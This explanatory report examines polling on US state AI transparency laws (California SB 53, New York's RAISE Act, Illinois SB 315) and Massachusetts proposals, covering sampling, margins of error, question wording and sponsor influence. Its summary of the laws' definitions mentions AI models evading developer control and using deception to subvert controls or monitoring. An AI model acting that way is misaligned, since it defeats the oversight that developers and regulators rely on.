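# Public support for mandatory AI incident reporting, safety disclosures and whistleblower protections

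## What would these laws require, and how is support for them measured?

Transparency laws for artificial intelligence (AI) require the companies that train the most powerful models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety failures to the authorities. Some also protect employees who raise safety concerns. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws of this kind, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. Since 2024, pollsters have asked Americans about such rules, often while a legislature was debating one of the bills, and often with funding from an organisation that had a stake in the result.

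Poll respondents tend to favour imposing these duties. In MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026), for instance, 75% of registered voters in Massachusetts supported a package of such duties. Whether that figure shows support for any enacted law depends on what the duties are and on how the pollster recruited and questioned the voters.

### Transparency measures and their alternatives

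Safety disclosure laws require a company to publish a safety plan describing how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The three state laws call this plan a "frontier AI framework", and some other bills call it a "safety and security protocol". Incident reporting laws require a company to tell a government body about serious safety failures within a fixed time. Whistleblower protections forbid a company from punishing workers who report dangers or violations to the authorities or within the company. These can all be called "transparency measures", since each brings information out of the company or up to its managers and none restricts what the company may build.

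A company can meet a safety disclosure requirement with a poor plan. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the California bill, calls the approach "very light-touch" and notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards. A developer only has to explain whether and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The duty still has some force, because a large developer faces a fine if it departs from its published plan or makes materially false statements about following it.

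Other proposals would impose different requirements. Licensing requires a company to get government permission before it builds or releases a model. A ban forbids the activity altogether. Mandatory testing requires the company to run checks on a model, and stricter versions require the model to pass them before release. Liability makes the company pay for harm after it occurs, which gives the company a reason to take care but leaves it largely free to decide how.

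Most poll respondents get only a short description of a law, which does not always make clear what kind of law it is. For example, New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and neither law makes the filing conditional on an official judging the model safe, so the requirement differs from a licence even though it sounds like one.

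Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit of whether the company has done what the law and its own plan require. This differs from mandatory testing because the auditor has no separate safety standard to apply to the model. The Massachusetts Senate has gone further and passed a provision under which independent evaluators would test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reported in early December that the provision was still stuck in negotiations with the House.

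A bill can offer developers protection from liability in return for disclosure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill separate from the law Illinois enacted, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A voter who wants companies to publish safety plans could reasonably oppose this liability shield.

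### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California's legislature began with a bill stricter than a disclosure law, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which it passed in 2024. The bill would have required companies that build large models to test them to make sure they do not harm people, according to NPR's *California could be the first state to require standards* (Myrow, 2024). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) adds that developers would have had to undergo annual third-party audits and keep the ability to shut their models down promptly, and that the Attorney General could have sued over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened an expert working group, which published its final report in June 2025.

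Wiener's next bill, SB 53, aimed to put that report into law and focused on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

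New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed after the legislature passed it. The version the State Senate passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models, according to its sponsor (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Her signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), listed published frameworks with standardised criteria and 72-hour incident reports among the changes. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Cooley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as the final version and says most of the changes bring the Act into line with California's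 law. Polls of New Yorkers on the RAISE Act in 2025 therefore described a bill that differs from the present law. California's legislators also narrowed their bill, SB 53, before passing it.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois, described it as based on the California and New York bills. Its audit requirement sets it apart, and *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) singles out this duty to have outsiders confirm that a company complies with its own safety commitments.

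California has plans that may take it beyond disclosure. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting. In November his office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The day before that announcement, Moses observed that nothing yet set a substantive standard for a frontier model to meet before release.

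### What the three laws require

The three laws share most of their definitions, often word for word (AGORA's archived copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, an amount of computing that the California committee called extraordinarily high. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

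Only large developers, those above the revenue threshold, must publish a safety plan, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, but a smaller company's report can be little more than a product description giving the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to do so.

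A safety plan must address "catastrophic risk", which the laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Job losses, misinformation and biased decisions fall outside the definition. Among Massachusetts voters who felt more concerned than excited about AI, the most common worry was jobs and the economy, at 32%.

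The definition of a reportable incident is narrower still. A "critical safety incident" means any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), or their alteration or theft, with death or bodily injury as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
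- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A model's deception of its developer must be reported even if nobody has been harmed. Other incidents must be reported only if they harm someone or cause large-scale damage, so the theft of a model that nobody has yet misused does not count. MassINC asked voters about "serious AI safety problems", and many of them probably had a much wider range of incidents in mind.

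The table sets out where the laws agree and differ. California's alone is in force as of December 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plan and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
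| What large developers publish | Safety plan; transparency report for each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the yearly audit |
| Reportable incident | The four kinds listed above | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having grounds to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours from having grounds to believe that one occurred |
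| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
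| Whistleblower clause | Yes | No | Yes |

In Illinois, the disclosure statement and whistleblower duties begin a year before the safety plan and the audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the New York and California requirements for the content of the safety plan and transparency report as identical. The New York sponsors saw more of a difference. They stressed in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that developers must describe their plans "in detail", a phrase that isn't in the California law, and must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

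The fines are small relative to the size of the companies. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a tiny fraction of that for the biggest companies. In California and Illinois, only the state Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly create no right for private citizens to sue.

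All three states also exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, which limits what the public can learn from them. Instead, each agency compiles anonymised, aggregated information once a year for the governor and legislature, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Anyone can read the safety plan, but a company may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

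### Whom the pollster reaches

A poll percentage describes a particular population and does not automatically apply to others. A sample of adults includes people who cannot vote or never do. Registered voters are a smaller group, and likely voters, the people a pollster expects to turn out, are a smaller group still. Each firm designs its own test for who counts as a likely voter. Adults are the natural group to poll to learn what the public wants, but a legislator worried about re-election may care more about likely voters.

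In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, which lets a statistician calculate how far the result is likely to differ from the true figure. MassINC drew names from the Massachusetts voter file, the state's list of registered voters, and reached people by telephone, by text message with a link to the survey, and online. Koczela (2026) calls this registration-based sampling in *How Massachusetts Sees AI*, the firm's slides on the same poll. The method does not solve the problem of people declining to answer, which every pollster now has.

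Members of an opt-in online panel have volunteered to take surveys, usually for a small reward, so nobody knows what chance a given citizen had of being included. The pollster tries to correct for this afterwards. For UMass Amherst/WCVB's *August 2026 Massachusetts Poll* (2026), the survey company YouGov, which runs such a panel, interviewed 833 registered voters and matched them down to 800 on gender, age, race and education. It matched them to a profile of the state's registered voters that it had built from the Current Population Survey, a large government survey. Matching makes a sample resemble the electorate on those traits, but cannot guarantee that it does on others. This is a particular concern for questions about AI, because people who volunteer for online surveys may well be more comfortable with technology than other people.

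Both kinds of poll then use weighting, which counts some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample has the same make-up as the population. MassINC interviewed extra Black, Latino and Asian American voters, at least 150 of each, so that it could report on each group separately. It then weighted the whole sample by race, age and gender, education, party and geography.

### How wide the margin of error is

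Weighting corrects known imbalances at some cost in precision, and the Massachusetts poll shows how much. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error on a percentage near 50 is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*), or about 0.98 / √*n*.

A simple random sample of 1,264 people would have a margin of error of about 2.76 points (0.98 / √1,264). MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models*, which had 1,264 respondents, reports 3.7 points, "inclusive of the design effect", the factor by which weighting and the sampling plan inflate the variance of a result. Here the design effect is (3.7 / 2.76)², or about 1.8, so the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of roughly 700 people (1,264 / 1.8).

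If 200 of the respondents belong to one party, the simple formula gives a margin of 0.98 / √200, or 6.9 points, for that group. If the weights vary as much within the group as across the whole sample, the margin grows by a factor of √1.8, to 9.3 points. A finding that 60% of those 200 people support a rule would then be compatible with a true figure from about 51% to 69%.

Comparisons between parties are even less precise, because both figures have sampling error. The partisan gap is support among Democrats minus support among Republicans, in percentage points. With 200 people in each group, each figure has a margin of 9.3 points and the gap has a margin of √(9.3² + 9.3²), or about 13 points, so a ten-point gap could easily be chance. Published polls also have wider margins for smaller groups. UMass Amherst's *Massachusetts Public Opinion Poll All Toplines & Crosstabs* (2025) gives a margin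 of 4.1 points for all 800 respondents and 6.1 for the 416 likely voters in the Democratic primary.

Margins of error from different firms are not always comparable. A Fox News poll on AI regulation reports plus or minus 3 points for 1,002 respondents. The simple formula gives the same figure, so the reported margin appears not to account for weighting, and the poll is not necessarily more precise than MassINC's. Emerson College Polling's *Voters Support Rent Control, Income Tax Limit Potential Ballot Initiatives* (2026) reports a "credibility interval", a similar-looking range based on a statistical model. None of these figures covers errors caused by the questions themselves.

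### What the pollster asks

Most polls on these laws offer four answers, from strongly support to strongly oppose. Total support adds the "strongly" and "somewhat" support answers together, and strong support counts only the first. The Massachusetts package had 75% total support and 51% strong support. Confusing the two measures can badly distort a result. GBH, a Boston broadcaster, reported that average support for nine separate duties was 56% across all respondents. In Koczela's slides, 56% is the average share of Republicans who *strongly* supported the duties. The corresponding average for all voters was 68%.

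Another weakness of the package question is that it is double-barrelled, meaning it combines several measures in one question. It described a proposal to make the largest AI companies assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the Attorney General and face penalties if they fail to comply. A voter who favours incident reporting but dislikes fines could not say so, and the answers don't show how much support each measure has. MassINC also asked about the duties one at a time, and strong support ranged from 79% for reporting a life-threatening problem within 24 hours to 56% for fines of up to $1 million per violation.

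Another problem is acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever a question proposes. It is a bigger worry when people have not thought about the subject, and 81% of these voters had heard little or nothing about their legislature's efforts on AI safety. One remedy is to make people choose between two opposing statements. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, paired most of its policy options with the strongest objection to each and asked several questions in more than one form. MassINC also included a forced choice, in which 59% said that government should oversee companies whose models create serious risks and 23% preferred to leave safety to the companies without government interference. The 59% is 16 points below the 75% who supported the package. The questions differ in content as well as format, so the gap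 does not measure acquiescence, but it is a reason to be wary of treating the 75% as a settled majority.

Question order can also affect answers, as Fox News warns in its method note. Just before its questions about legislation, the MassINC poll asked respondents how likely AI was to enable chemical, biological or nuclear harms "without regulations and legal safeguards". This probably affected their answers about legislation, but the poll does not show by how much.

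Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, paid for the Massachusetts survey. The company had supported SB 53 in California, and one of its lobbyists was publicly urging states to legislate when the poll came out. A sponsor is more likely to influence a poll through the choice of topics, the wording and the decision to publish than by tampering with the answers. An industry group that opposes a bill can influence a poll in the same ways. The best safeguard is the full questionnaire, which MassINC released with its results. It shows that voters judged each of the nine duties without hearing a cost or a counter-argument.

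## What did California and New York voters say about SB 53 and the RAISE Act?

Most of the evidence comes from two 2025 polls, both taken before either bill became law. In California, 77% of adults wanted government to require AI companies to run safety tests on their most advanced systems and provide a detailed plan for preventing harm, but the question did not name SB 53. In New York, a polling firm reported that 84% of registered voters supported the RAISE Act. The firm's published description of the bill covers testing and safeguards but omits safety plans and incident reports, which are the core of the final law.

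### The Carnegie survey of Californians

The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,601 California adults, whom YouGov surveyed between 27 June and 24 July 2025. Carnegie California is the West Coast programme of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. YouGov interviewed 1,510 people in English or Spanish and narrowed them to a sample of 1,500 matched on gender, age, race and education. It added 101 current or former community college students because much of the survey concerned jobs and training. It then weighted the combined sample on the same four traits and on 2024 presidential vote.

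The reported margin of error is 3.4 points, compared with about 2.4 for a simple random sample of 1,601 people. The design effect is therefore roughly 1.9, so the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 830.

Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that funds work on technology and society, funded the survey. Carnegie took advice from outsiders, including advocacy groups, local government and universities, but its own team decided the questions and methods. Some Carnegie scholars had contributed to the working-group report on which Senator Wiener based SB 53. However, the survey was broad, covering work, privacy, elections and public services, and it could not have been used to help pass the bill because Carnegie published it on 9 October 2025, ten days after Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

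On the question closest to SB 53, 57% of respondents strongly agreed and 20% somewhat agreed that government should require both the safety tests and the plan. Like MassINC's package question in Massachusetts, it asked for a single answer about more than one measure. Under its wording, companies would "provide" a plan, perhaps only to officials, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. "The government" could also mean either the state or federal government.

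Respondents probably also had a broad idea of the harm that a plan should prevent. When Carnegie asked which AI risks worried people most, 72% chose intrusions on privacy and 65% chose spam or fraud. Privacy violations and everyday fraud fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Fewer people, 56%, chose loss of human control over AI, which the law covers in its more extreme forms. Only 38% chose the use of AI to help build or acquire chemical, biological or radiological weapons, one of the main dangers the law addresses.

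Carnegie asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement, and the tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised the 77% somewhat. However, respondents did not agree with every statement. Only about 20% agreed that they could control what personal information AI systems use, and most disagreed that they could trust companies to protect their data. 72% agreed that organisations investing in AI should help establish guidelines for its safe use. At least 49% of respondents must have agreed with both that statement and the one about government requirements (77 + 72 − 100), so much of the support for requirements came from people who also wanted companies to help set the standards.

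Klaus and colleagues don't break down answers to the question on tests and plans by party. On a related question, 76% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans agreed that making AI safe needs a nationwide effort across government, industry, universities and civil society. The parties differed more on whether safety should take priority over innovation, with 60% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans saying it should. A partisan gap of around ten points on tests and plans would fit with these answers, but that is a guess.

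The survey covered all adults, so the 77% may underestimate support among voters. When Carnegie asked about whistleblowers, for example, support was 83% among registered voters and 60% among everyone else.

### Why there is so little polling on SB 53 itself

No pollster appears to have published a survey in 2025 that asked Californians about SB 53 by name or described its main provisions. This is partly because SB 53 became a safety disclosure bill quite late. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed mainly protected whistleblowers who raised concerns about critical risks and set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. On 9 July, Wiener announced amendments to promote "industry-wide transparency", which Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, welcomed the same day.

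By then, YouGov had been interviewing Californians for Carnegie for twelve days. Carnegie had held its workshops on the survey the previous winter, so it probably did not intend its question about tests and plans to describe SB 53. The question is closer to SB 1047, the testing bill that Newsom had vetoed.

Shortly before the final votes, legislators changed SB 53 again, removing a requirement for independent audits and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Newsom signed the bill at the end of September. Pollsters therefore had less than three months to ask about SB 53 as a transparency bill, and only a few weeks to describe the version that became law.

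SB 53 also drew less public opposition than SB 1047. Transformer reported that technology companies were still lobbying against it, but mostly in private. Several polls had asked about SB 1047, including Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). Campaigners may have seen less need to pay for new ones when the opposition was quieter. When Transformer assessed whether Newsom would sign SB 53, it could cite only polling on whether Democrats trusted AI developers to regulate themselves.

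Carnegie's survey described CalCompute more closely than any other part of SB 53. It asked about a publicly available computing cluster, created by the state, for research into safe and equitable AI. Only 45% supported the idea, which Transformer had called uncontroversial. A majority of Democrats (56%) supported it, while a plurality of Republicans (42%) opposed it. The 77% therefore can't be assumed to apply to everything in the bill.

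Another large California survey took place too early to measure what Californians thought of the expanded SB 53. Diffusion's *California AI Compass* describes interviews with 1,400 residents between 29 April and 8 May 2025, two months before Wiener expanded the bill. The advocacy group TechEquity, a partner in the research, published its own report on the results, *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025). It opens with the use of AI to decide who gets housing, food and healthcare, and with TechEquity's complaint that industry pressure had weakened the state's rules on automated decisions. SB 53 does not deal with these subjects.

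The next poll related to SB 53 covered a single congressional district, after the law had taken effect. Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reported that most voters in California's 23rd district opposed efforts by their Republican congressman, Jay Obernolte, to weaken protections against catastrophic AI risks. A majority in a Republican-held seat is interesting, but the Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the positions it was testing, and few people will endorse "weakening" a protection when asked in those terms. A fairer poll would also give respondents Obernolte's reasons for wanting to change the law.

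### The Beacon poll of New Yorkers

Beacon Research asked New York voters specifically about the RAISE Act. *NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025) reports that 84% supported it and 8% opposed it. Support was 87% among Democrats, 82% among Republicans and 71% among unaffiliated voters. Beacon, which Shelter heads, interviewed 1,002 registered voters online from 15 to 20 May 2025 and gives a credibility interval of plus or minus 3.5 points.

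Shelter's article appeared on 9 June on Empire Report, a New York news site, while the legislature was considering the bill. It was labelled "sponsored content", meaning someone paid to publish it. The sponsor may also have paid for the poll, but neither the sponsor nor the survey's client appears to be public. Empire Report has labelled other polls more clearly. Its 2024 *NEW POLL* on a state-backed AI computing project, for example, ran under the name of its sponsor, the technology trade group Tech:NYC.

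Shelter openly argues for the bill in the article, calling it "commonsense policy" and telling legislators that voters will reward them for supporting it. He has long worked for the campaign committee of the Assembly's Democrats, and his firm has worked for large labour unions. None of this makes the figures wrong, but Beacon, unlike MassINC, does not appear to have released its questionnaire.

Shelter's description of the bill is the best available evidence of what respondents heard. He said it would require companies that develop the most advanced AI systems to test them before release for catastrophic risks, such as disruption of the power grid or automated crime. If the tests found serious threats, the companies would have to add reasonable safeguards or answer to the Attorney General. Economic Security Project Action had used very similar wording for SB 1047 the year before, which also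 mentioned testing, "reasonable safeguards" and the power grid. It seems likely that Beacon's question was worded similarly.

If so, respondents heard about only part of the bill. The version the legislature passed that June did contain strong restrictions. According to TechRepublic's *New York's RAISE Act* (2025), it prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the Attorney General seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But it also required companies to publish a safety protocol and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Shelter mentions neither duty.

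Later revisions to align the Act with SB 53 made the mismatch worse. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported in December that the governor had crossed out all of the original text. The sponsors then won some concessions. For example, Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) notes that a safety plan must explain how a developer will "handle" risks, while the California law says "approach". But the final law consists mainly of the publishing and reporting duties that Shelter had left out, and its maximum fines are a tenth of those in the bill the legislature passed.

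Another Beacon result suggests that some of the support was shallow. Only 60% of respondents thought the RAISE Act would make families safer, and 9% thought it would not. So at least 24% supported the bill without saying it would make families safer. They may have had other reasons, or seen little harm in a bill that sounded sensible.

### Do Beacon's figures add up?

A poll's overall result must equal the average of its subgroups' results, weighted by subgroup size, so readers can check the published figures without the full data.

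Suppose that the sample had two Democrats for every Republican, which is close to the ratio among New York's registered voters. Support across those two groups would then average (2 × 87 + 82) / 3, or 85.3%. If *u* is the share of unaffiliated voters, the total comes to 84% when

85.3 × (1 − *u*) + 71 × *u* = 84.

The solution is *u* = 0.09, so unaffiliated voters would have made up about a tenth of the sample, but they are about a quarter of the electorate. The state's enrolment table for February 2025, posted by Warren County, lists 13.15 million voters, of whom 6.30 million (47.9%) are Democrats, 2.98 million (22.6%) are Republicans and 3.29 million (25.0%) have no party. NYPIRG's *Latest Voter Enrollment Data Shows Dems Continue to Slip, Republicans Inch Upwards* (2025) gives nearly the same shares for November 2025.

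Weighted by the February party shares, Beacon's party figures average 82%, which is below its reported total. Members of minor parties, who are about 4% of voters, do not explain the gap, because the total would be only 82.4% even if all of them had supported the bill. Rounding does not explain it either. Sampling error cannot explain it, because the total and the party figures come from the same respondents.

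Pollsters often ask people which party they identify with, regardless of how they registered, and then ask independents which party they lean towards. If Beacon counted the leaners as Democrats and Republicans, the remaining group could easily shrink to a tenth of the sample without the sample being unusual. The 71% would then describe only people with no party leaning.

The figures by race are harder to explain. Shelter reports support of 97% among Black voters, 90% among white voters and 79% among Hispanic voters. In the Marist Poll (2025) of New York that April, registered voters were about 60% white, 13% Black, 15% Latino and 12% other. With those weights, total support would be 84% only if support in the "other" group were 46%, far below that of any group Shelter lists. White voters were also more supportive than Democrats, Republicans or unaffiliated voters, which is strange because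 nearly all white voters belong to one of those three groups.

The article may have swapped the white and Hispanic figures. If white support was 79% and Hispanic support 90%, support among the remaining voters would have to be 87%, which is plausible. Nothing confirms this, but summaries of polls do sometimes contain such mistakes. For example, Klaus and colleagues write that 97% of Californians aged 45 and over, and 69% of those under 45, strongly agreed that AI safety needs a nationwide effort. Yet they put total agreement among all adults at 67%, which is impossible if both age groups were above it.

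Beacon's regional results are consistent with its statewide figure. New York City has 39% of the state's registered voters, and the results for the city, the suburbs and upstate average 84% when weighted by registration.

| Beacon's breakdown | Support | Weights | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Democrats 87%, Republicans 82%, unaffiliated 71% | State registration, minor parties excluded | 82% |
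| Race | Black 97%, white 90%, Hispanic 79% | Marist Poll, with all other voters assumed to be at 79% | 88% |
| Region | New York City 87%, suburbs 82%, upstate 83% | State registration by county | 84% |

The implied totals range from 82% to 88%, so the finding that a large majority favoured the bill as Beacon described it holds despite the problems. The problems matter more for claims about particular groups. If Beacon's sample matched the registration figures, it had about 480 Democrats and 227 Republicans, and the five-point gap between them had a margin of error of about six points even before allowing for weighting. The poll is therefore consistent both with no difference between the parties and with a gap of more than ten points.

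Governor Hochul's job approval ratings offer a rough outside check on Beacon's sample. Shelter writes that her approval had "jumped" to 54%, with 41% disapproving. NY State of Politics' *Majority of voters want someone else over Hochul as governor in 2026* (2025) reports that a Siena College poll released as Beacon was finishing its interviews put her at 50% to 46%, little changed from the month before. Two polls of this size can easily differ by four points through chance, but Beacon's sample could also have leaned slightly towards Democrats. Such a lean would affect support for a bill that both parties backed less than it would affect a Democratic governor's ratings.

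### Other polls in New York

The same Siena poll found that 82% of voters supported requiring companies to offer an easy way to cancel subscriptions, including 86% of Democrats, 76% of Republicans and 79% of independents, according to WAMC's *New Yorkers like some of Hochul's policies* (2025). The RAISE Act's 84% in Beacon's poll is about as high, which makes that result easier to believe. The similarity also suggests that New Yorkers readily approve of rules that sound useful and seem to impose costs only on companies.

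There appears to be no second published poll of New Yorkers on the RAISE Act. The closest is Siena Research Institute's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI*, a March 2026 survey of 810 residents about AI in general. It found that 43% thought the disadvantages of AI were too great, 37% thought the advantages outweighed them, and 19% did not know. Siena reached about half of its respondents by landline or mobile phone and the rest through an online panel. It also weighted the sample to match party registration, which prevents a mismatch like the one in Beacon's party figures.

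Together with Beacon's result, these answers suggest that many supporters of the bill were not hostile to AI. Even if everyone in the 43% favoured it, about half of the 84% would have to be people who were positive or unsure about the technology. The comparison is only approximate because the two surveys were ten months apart and covered slightly different populations.

### How much of this was support for disclosure?

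Campaigners for the RAISE Act used Beacon's 84% figure as if it applied to disclosure. Care2's online petition, *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act*, introduces the bill in almost the same words as Shelter, mentioning tests before release, reasonable safeguards and the Attorney General. In the letter for supporters to send to Hochul, however, the bill "simply requires" the largest developers to publish and follow safety protocols and report major incidents. Both the introduction and the letter cite the 84% as support for "the bill's goals".

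There is a reasonable argument for applying the figure to a weaker law. Voters who want the state to force companies to test their models and fix what they find would presumably prefer a law requiring published plans and incident reports to no law. Support for the weaker law should therefore be at least as high as support for the stronger one, and it might be higher, because disclosure could also attract people who think mandatory testing goes too far.

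But some voters who want testing may see little value in a document that a company writes about itself. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI and a prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer he doubted that mandatory disclosures about biological risks would make the average American trust AI companies more. He added that SB 53 could still be worth passing. Voters might also object if legislators offered a disclosure law in place of the tougher bill. Beacon's poll cannot settle the matter because its respondents do not seem to have heard about disclosure.

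Carnegie's question is better evidence on safety plans because it mentioned one. If everyone who agreed had considered and favoured both parts of the question, then at least 77% of Californian adults wanted companies to have to provide a plan. But some probably responded to the idea of safety testing and paid little attention to the rest, so support for the plan alone could be higher or lower than 77%. The survey did not measure that support separately, but it would be surprising if it were below half, given that 57% agreed strongly with the combination.

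Neither poll has a published result on incident reporting. Whistleblower protection was the only one of the three transparency measures that had its own question. That question was in Carnegie's survey, and 79% of adults supported the measure.

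## Which duties do voters support most when asked about each one separately?

Among Massachusetts voters, support is highest for making AI companies report urgent dangers and lowest for fining companies that break the rules. In the MassINC poll of 1,264 registered voters, conducted between 23 June and 1 July 2026, at least 77% supported each of nine duties when asked about them one at a time. Anthropic, an AI developer that favours laws of this kind, sponsored the poll.

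### The sample and the sponsor

MassINC drew its sample from the state's voter file, and many respondents made little use of AI. Of those sampled, 27% had not used an AI tool in the past year, while 39% used one at least a few times a week. Counting independents who lean towards a party, 55% were Democrats and 31% Republicans. Republicans supported the duties less strongly, so support would probably be somewhat less strong in a more evenly divided state.

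Anthropic had a direct interest in the debate. It had endorsed the safety provisions that the Massachusetts legislature was considering, according to State House News Service's *Poll* (2026). The House Ways and Means Committee had dropped such provisions from its economic development bill, but the Senate was about to debate a version that kept them. MassINC moved its presentation of the poll from 8 July to 20 July, which turned out to be the week of the Senate debate. Anthropic sponsored the event, where Koczela presented the results and the company's state and local government relations lead spoke on the panel. Its rival OpenAI was more critical of the state's plans, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026).

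None of MassINC's published questions told voters that an AI company backed the rules. Knowing this might have changed some answers. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a self-funded national poll, 43% of adults thought the regulations AI companies had proposed were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

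### The nine results

The table lists the nine duties in order of total support, followed by the two questions about whole sets of rules. The remaining respondents did not know or declined to answer.

| What voters judged | Strong support | Total support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report within 24 hours any problem that threatens imminent death or serious injury | 79% | 91% | 5% |
| Protect employees who report serious safety problems from retaliation | 74% | 88% | 6% |
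| Update the safety plan at least once a year | 68% | 87% | 6% |
| Tell the Attorney General about serious safety problems within 15 days of finding them | 68% | 86% | 7% |
| Publicly explain how they handle major risks | 66% | 86% | 8% |
| Regularly check whether their systems could cause very serious harm | 70% | 85% | 9% |
| Check whether safety steps are working | 70% | 85% | 7% |
| Publicly explain any major change to the safety plan | 64% | 85% | 8% |
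| Pay up to $1 million for each violation of the state's AI safety laws | 56% | 77% | 11% |
| *The proposed Massachusetts package* | 51% | 75% | 13% |
| *Requirements like those of New York and California* | 56% | 79% | 12% |

These totals are sums of rounded figures. MassINC Polling Group's one-page summary gives 90% for 24-hour reporting and 84% for checking whether systems could cause serious harm, probably because the pollster rounded after adding.

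Some of the differences between duties are too small to mean much. The same people judged all nine, so the margin of error on a gap depends on how many of them supported one duty but not the other. If *s* is that share, *d* is the gap and *n* is the effective sample size (about 700 here, after allowing for weighting), the margin is

1.96 × √((*s* − *d*²) / *n*).

Support for fines is 77%, 8 points below the next-lowest duties. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap. At most 38% of voters can have supported only one of the two, because 23% didn't support fines and 15% didn't support the other duty, so the margin of error on the gap is at most 4.5 points. The order of the seven duties between 85% and 88% is unreliable, because they differ by at most 3 points and the margin of error would be about 3.3 points if 20% of voters gave different answers on two of them.

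The duties differ more clearly in strong support. Whistleblower protection had 74% strong support, compared with 66% for making companies publicly explain how they handle major risks, and that gap is also too large to put down to chance. Voters seem to back all three transparency measures, but they are somewhat less enthusiastic about safety disclosure than about whistleblower protection or urgent incident reporting.

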